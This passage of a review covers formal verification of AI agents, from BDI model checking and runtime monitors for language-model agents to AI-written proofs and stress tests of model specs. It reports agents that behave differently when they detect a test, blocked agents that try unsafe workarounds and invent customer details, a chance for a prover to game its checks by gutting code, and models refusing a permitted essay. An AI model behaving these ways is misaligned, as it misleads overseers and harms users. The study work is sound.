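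Santos-Grueiro also proves that the change in behaviour is limited by how much the agent's observations reveal about whether it is in a test. In this example, seeing whether there are guardrails gives the agent about 0.22 nats of information, so the bound allows behaviour to differ by up to 66 percentage points. The actual maximum is 50 points, because half the layouts in use look just like tests. Making tests more like ordinary use therefore helps, even if nobody can make them identical.

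### Compared with model checking

| | Model checking | Value alignment verification |
|---|---|---|
| What it needs | The agent program, an environment model and a formula | An agent that answers queries, a list of features, and the person's reward weights or preferences |
| What it guarantees | Every run that the environment model allows satisfies the formula | The agent's value is within ε of the best in every state, if the agent is rational |
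| Where it trusts a person | To write the right formula | To choose features that include everything important, and to score or compare outcomes correctly |

A written reward function can be wrong in the same way as a written formula. If the reward is the amount of dirt collected, a vacuum cleaner that dumps its dirt and collects it again counts as perfectly aligned. Preferences are better in this respect because a person who compares that run with one that leaves the floor clean will choose the clean floor, but the test has to include that comparison.

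The guarantees also differ on rare disasters. A safety property forbids an event on every run, while a value is an average, so good outcomes can offset bad ones. With ε = 1, an agent may take a 1 in 1,000 risk of an accident that the person scores at −1,000. A formula works better for a short prohibition, and a reward function works better for choices such as the one between routes, where no single rule determines how many minutes saved would justify passing a person.

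Both methods use judgements made at one time. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review, describes human values as competing, changing and sensitive to context, and recommends regular monitoring throughout a system's life. Regular tests would need many judgements, and software increasingly supplies them. According to *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of robot evaluation methods, some systems show a vision-language model the frames of a recording and have it estimate how much of the task is complete, while others have it score the whole run. This makes frequent testing practical, but the tester must trust that the model's judgements match those the person would make.

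Brown and colleagues' theorem fits BDI agents badly because they usually have no reward function to report. The tester has only the agent's actions to go on, and testing those requires examining every state. This is impractical for most agents, but a model checker already does it for finite agent programs. If the supervisor could supply reward weights, engineers could export the program's state graph with its probabilities, calculate the value of the agent's choices in every state and compare it with the best achievable value. The result would depend on the environment model and the supervisor's weights, but not on whether the agent was rational.

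## Language-model agents and rules translated from ordinary language

When a language model makes an agent's decisions, it chooses each action by generating text. Such an agent has no plan library for a model checker to search and no stored beliefs for it to check when evaluating the operator `B`. The model may write "the customer has confirmed" while it reasons, but nothing guarantees that its next action depends on that sentence. A BDI interpreter, by contrast, checks the agent's stored beliefs before it starts a plan.

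A checker also cannot try every output, because a model that picks each fragment of text from a vocabulary of 100,000 can produce 10⁵⁰⁰ different outputs of 100 fragments. Engineers therefore check things outside the model, such as its tool calls, which are structured requests to other software. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of such agents. The checks apply at four places.

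| What engineers check | When | What a pass covers |
|---|---|---|
| The code and workflow around the model | Before deployment | Every path through a fixed workflow |
| A plan the model proposes | Before the agent acts | That plan, if the agent follows it |
| Each tool call | Just before it takes effect | That call, or a few steps ahead |
| The trace, a record of what the agent did | Afterwards | That trace |

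Only the workflow check resembles the proofs about BDI agents, because it covers runs that haven't happened yet. One system in the review, AgentVerify, treats the language model as a component that may return any of its permitted outputs, much as Dennis and colleagues let any listed percept arrive at any time. If the surrounding code requires human approval before every payment, a proof can show that no payment goes out without approval, whatever the model outputs. The same method can't show that the agent ever finishes a task, because some permitted outputs do nothing useful. It also needs a workflow fixed in advance, and most deployed agents plan as they go.

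### One rule, two formulas

For a plan or a trace, the usual procedure starts with a rule in ordinary language. A person or a language model translates it into a formula, software compares the formula with the plan or trace, and the result is a verdict. Suppose a shop gives its support agent this rule: "Get the customer's confirmation before issuing a refund." Here are two reasonable translations:

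- Confirm once: `¬refund W confirm`
- Confirm every time: `(¬refund W confirm) ∧ □(refund → ●(¬refund W confirm))`

As in the platoon example, `W` is "weak until", so the shorter formula forbids refunds until the customer first confirms. The longer one adds that after each refund, the agent must wait for a new confirmation before issuing another. The symbol `●` means "in the next step, if there is one". Traces are finite, so with the ordinary `○`, any trace that ended in a refund would fail because it has no next step.

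| Step | Event | Confirm once | Confirm every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent offers to refund a £40 kettle | No violation | No violation |
| 2 | The customer says yes | No violation | No violation |
| 3 | The agent refunds £40 | No violation | No violation |
| 4 | The agent refunds £25 for a toaster | No violation | Violation |

The trace passes one check and fails the other, and the shop's sentence doesn't determine which result is right. If the customer had said yes to both refunds at step 2, the stricter formula would reject a trace the shop is happy with. Neither formula mentions amounts, so both would accept a £400 refund after the customer confirmed £40.

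A person or another language model also has to decide whether the customer's reply counts as `confirm`. The verdict depends on that decision when the reply is ambiguous, such as "I suppose so" or "yes, but only if it's quick".

### Valid formulas with the wrong meaning

Language models rarely make grammatical mistakes in these translations. Dantas and colleagues report that leading models write valid temporal formulas more than 90% of the time but do much worse on meaning. Their clearest figures come from Planetarium, a benchmark in which models translate descriptions of planning problems into PDDL, a formal planning language. Software then tests whether each translation is equivalent to a correct one.

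| Model | Valid PDDL | Correct meaning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, without extra training | 96.1% | 24.8% |
| Best model with extra training | Not given in the review | 34.2% |

About three in four of GPT-4o's valid translations had the wrong meaning. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models are far stronger, so these scores probably understate what translators can do now. The scores are also for translating planning problems, which describe what exists and what the goal is, rather than temporal rules. For temporal rules, Dantas and colleagues found no study in which fewer than 10% of translations had the wrong meaning on open-ended tasks.

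Some translators ask the user a question when a rule is ambiguous, and others split a long rule into simpler parts. Dantas and colleagues conclude that both methods reduce errors but don't eliminate them. Asking seems better for the refund rule, since only the shopkeeper has the missing information.

In another study in the review, a language model translated both the plans and the rules for a model checker. With GPT-5, the verdicts on whether plans conformed to their rules scored an F1 of 96.3%. This is good evidence that the translations were right on those problems, because a wrong translation often gives a wrong verdict. But nobody checked whether the generated state graphs meant the same as the plans, and a new task has no known correct verdicts for comparison. A model that translates both the plan and the rule can also mistranslate them in the same way. For example, it might count the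 agent's own offer as a confirmation in both, and the check would pass despite the error.

### Safe steps and unfinished tasks

Runtime monitoring, which checks actions while the agent works, is the most mature way to enforce a rule. AgentSpec, a rule-based monitor, prevented more than 90% of unsafe executions by agents that write code, and checking a rule took milliseconds. ProbGuard estimates the probability of a future violation from earlier traces. It reduced household agents' unsafe behaviour by 65.37%, and in driving tests it gave warnings up to 15.84 seconds ahead without false alarms.

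Dantas and colleagues point out that such guarantees cover one step or a short horizon. Suppose a travel agent's rules permit it to cancel a flight when the customer asks to change it, but forbid it to book a new one without a valid payment card. A monitor that examines one action at a time allows the cancellation. If the card then turns out to have expired, the customer has no flight even though the agent has broken no rule. To prevent this, the monitor would have to determine before the cancellation whether the agent could still finish safely afterwards, whatever the card check returned. This is the game between agent and environment from the realizability test, and it requires a model of what may happen next.

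The review reports that on customer-service tasks in the τ-Bench benchmark, enforcement stopped up to 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. Blocked agents looked for other routes, some unsafe, and sometimes invented the customer details that a procedure required. Repeated unsafe attempts partly explain the low success rate. If an agent attempts ten unsafe actions during a task and the monitor independently stops each with probability 0.94, it stops all ten only about 54% of the time, and even then the agent may not have done what the customer wanted.

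Other evidence suggests that this drawback is avoidable. Agent-C makes the model generate a permitted tool call in place of a forbidden one. It raised GPT-5's conformance to the rules from 83.7% to 100%, and the share of useful work rose from 66.1% to 70.6%. The Agent-C and τ-Bench results come from different tests, so they don't show that replacing actions would have helped the τ-Bench agents, but replacement at least gives the agent a permitted action to take. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence as very low for seven of the field's nine main claims, since each rests on one or two studies in narrow settings. Their own search also missed ten relevant earlier papers, which they found when they repeated it in September 2026.

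### Proofs that a language model writes

Language models can also write the proofs. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude, Anthropic's language model, proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. These proofs cover ordinary code, not the behaviour of a language model, but agents run on such code and call it as tools.

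The team avoided writing specifications by using tests that already existed. A fuzz test feeds random data to a library to see whether it crashes, through a short program called a fuzz harness. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, explain how the team turned each harness into a theorem:

1. A compiler combines the library and its harness into one program for RISC-V, a type of processor, and adds checks that make memory errors crash the program.
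2. Software combines this program with mathematical models of the processor and of Linux. It generates the theorem that the program ends normally on every input smaller than 64 megabytes.
3. Claude writes a proof in the proof assistant Rocq, which checks every step.
4. If Claude finds a real bug, it corrects the library and proves the theorem for the new version.

In the last step, Claude could easily cheat by making the library do nothing, because it would then never crash. The team therefore penalised changes to the code, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a change affected, and audited the changes. The project covered 239 harnesses and found hundreds of bugs, some of which appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes. Nobody has to read the proofs, which typically have about 600,000 lines.

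According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the work took a few weeks. The proofs assume a fixed memory budget and programs that do one thing at a time, and they do not rule out other bugs in the libraries. Users also have to trust Rocq, the theorem's wording, and the models of the processor and Linux.

Those models can be wrong. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes a separate project that used AI agents to verify xv6, a small operating system for teaching. The proof is about 1.6 million lines long, or some 240 lines for each of the 6,657 lines of code. The work exposed 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the standard mathematical model of RISC-V that the proof relied on.

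Dennis and colleagues preferred model checking partly because theorem proving needs experts, and these projects weaken that reason. An AI agent might now prove that a BDI interpreter follows the rules of its language, or that the rescue robot never gives up early, whatever the size of the grid.

### A correct proof that misses a bug

Lim and colleagues use a small library to show what a fuzz harness can leave out. The library has three functions, which open a data stream, read from it and close it. The harness opens a stream, reads from it once and closes it, and the theorem that this sequence never crashes is true.

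The bug appears on the next read. Suppose a stream holds 64 bytes and a program asks for 40 bytes twice. After the first read, 24 bytes remain, so the library should shorten the second request to 24. Instead, it compares the request with the total of 64, leaves it at 40, and reads 16 bytes past the end. The harness never reads in chunks like this, although any ordinary program may.

If the specification is written as "if φ, then ψ", the mistake is in φ, the assumption about the environment. The requirement ψ, never crashing, is sensible, but the harness assumes that everyone reads only once. An environment model for the obstacle robot would have a similar flaw if it never included an obstacle and a path together.

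The remedy that Lim and colleagues propose is a verification harness, which turns its input into an arbitrary series of legal calls. A proof about it would cover every program that uses the library properly. AI agents extract the rules for legal use from the code and documentation and write the rules about order in temporal logic, for example:

`(¬read W open) ∧ □(close → ○(¬read W open))`

Nobody may read before the first opening, or after a closing until the next opening. For 29 of the libraries from the Anthropic project, the new harnesses call 89.3% of the available functions on average, compared with 22.1% for the fuzz harnesses. These percentages count a function as covered even if the harness uses it only narrowly.

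The printed example shows how easily a specification can still omit cases. Lim and colleagues criticise fuzz harnesses for ignoring programs that have several streams open at once, but their example harness permits only one. The documentation rule allows reads up to the full size of the 64-byte buffer, but the harness computes the length as a remainder after division by 64, so it requests at most 63 bytes. A proof about this harness would therefore not cover the 64-byte read that the original fuzz harness makes. Both omissions are small and easy to correct, and the example is only an illustration, but they make the specification too weak, and a successful proof would not reveal that.

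Lim and colleagues reviewed all 29 harnesses by hand and report that light inspection was enough. They have not proved the new theorems, which are harder because the library's state carries over from one call to the next. For the small library, a proof would have to show that no series of calls can move the reading position past the end of the stream. They released the harnesses as challenges for other people's provers.

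### Whether cheap proofs move the risk

Lim and colleagues argue that the bottleneck is now deciding what to prove, rather than how to prove it. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) reach the same conclusion in *The proof is in the spec*, a post from a company that sells verification.

Proving that a program meets its specification can make specification mistakes a larger share of the remaining faults, but it does not add to their number. Suppose a program has ten faults, of which eight violate the specification and two are things the specification wrongly permits. A proof, with the corrections it requires, removes the eight. The program is much better, although the two specification mistakes, which were there from the start, now make up all of its faults instead of a fifth.

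The risk grows if people take less care over specifications or rely more heavily on the word "verified". Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, gives a reason to expect both. When a proof took years, readers could assume the theorem was not trivial, because the researchers' reputations depended on it. Other experts then reviewed and built on the work, and still found bugs. A proof that takes an AI agent a few days gives readers no such assurance, and Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of "formally verified" software perhaps a thousandfold. He wants people to stop using that phrase and instead name the properties they have verified.

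Making proofs easier to produce can also improve specifications. Tolmach and Klaus describe how the head of Anthropic's coding tool used a couple of short prompts to have a Claude model formalise one of the company's software kits, which led to 16 sets of corrections. They attribute this to the need to state behaviour and assumptions explicitly. Engineers can also run more coverage tests, in which a prover attempts the same theorem for a program with one plan deleted. Even with these methods, they still need the shopkeeper's answer about refunds.

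### Documents that describe how a model should behave

AI laboratories also write specifications for their language models, but in prose documents called constitutions or model specs, which set out principles and rules for the model's replies. No tool can prove that a principle such as "assume best intentions" is consistent with a rule against giving dangerous information. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for such conflicts by experiment.

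Zhang and colleagues began with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in conversations, and sampled 150,000 pairs. Language models then wrote requests that set the two values in a pair against each other. In one request, a user wants a paragraph promising the board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats. Twelve models from four companies answered the requests, and another model scored each answer on both values, from 0 (strongly against) to 6 (strongly for). The researchers calculated the standard deviation of the twelve scores for each value and used the larger of the two as their measure of disagreement. More than 70,000 requests produced substantial disagreement.

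They then checked answers from five OpenAI models against OpenAI's model spec, the only detailed one publicly available at the time. Three language models judged each answer. In the table, an answer fails if most judges called it non-compliant or ambiguous.

| Sample of 1,000 requests | All five answers pass | All five answers fail |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 76.1% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 3.6% |
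| High disagreement among the five OpenAI models | 17.9% | 5.1% |

If five very different answers to a request all fail, perhaps no answer could pass. In one such case, helping the user broke the safety rules, and refusing broke the principle of assuming good intentions. Rules that conflict this way are an unrealizable specification written in prose, because a user can send a request to which no reply satisfies every rule. But even in the last row, at least one answer passed for about 95% of the requests, so complete conflicts seem uncommon. Five models from one company may also all fail because they share a fault from training.

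All five models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues consider this a violation, because the spec says no topic is off limits and includes an example in which the model writes a business plan for a tobacco company without moral comment. Someone else might reply that a business plan need not contain false claims about medicine. As in the four cases for programs and specifications, the conflict does not show whether the models or the spec is wrong.

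The tests found gaps in the spec as well as conflicts. When a user asked how to build weapons for self-defence, all the OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a gun. Some suggested safer ways to protect oneself and others offered no alternative, but the judges passed them all. The spec permitted both kinds of answer and gave no reason to prefer the helpful one.

The judges often disagreed. Across 5,000 answers, Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% as problematic, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5% and o3 35.5%. One answer outlined a home-school science course without evolution or climate change, as the parent had asked. o3 accepted it because it contained nothing false, while Claude 4 Sonnet counted the omission of established theories as an inaccuracy. These models are now old, so the percentages do not describe current ones, but a stronger judge would still have to decide whether such an omission counts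 as an inaccuracy.

This matters beyond the experiment because laboratories apply their documents partly by training models on example answers and graders' scores. Many graders are themselves language models given the document, and in practice the trained model learns what the graders reward. A laboratory that replaced o3 with Claude 4 Sonnet as its grader would be training towards a stricter standard, even if the document stayed the same. The example answers cannot settle which standard the model learns, because many rules fit any set of examples.

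### Keeping a BDI agent in charge

Engineers can avoid some of these problems by using a language model without letting it make the decisions. Luckcuck and colleagues' rover already uses image recognition this way. In the shop, a language model could read the customer's messages and report percepts such as `refund_requested` and `confirmed`. A BDI agent would choose the action, and the language model would then put that decision into polite English.

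This restores the plan library and the beliefs, so AJPF could check a property such as:

`□(A refund → B confirmed)`

If the environment model allows any combination of percepts from the language model, passing the check would mean that the agent never issues a refund without believing that the customer has confirmed. But if the language model reports a customer's "I suppose so" as a confirmation, the agent issues the refund and still satisfies the property, like the robot whose camera misses a wall. Someone must also decide whether the belief should lapse before the next refund. This is the same choice as the one between the two refund formulas.

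The agent is less flexible as a result, because it can handle only the situations for which it has plans. A language model could propose a new plan when none applies, but adding it to the library changes the verified program. The new plan might take priority over an old one, as following the path did over stopping, so the engineers would have to repeat the check. For the agents in the earlier studies, the check took from seconds to many hours, and hours would be too long for a customer waiting for an answer.
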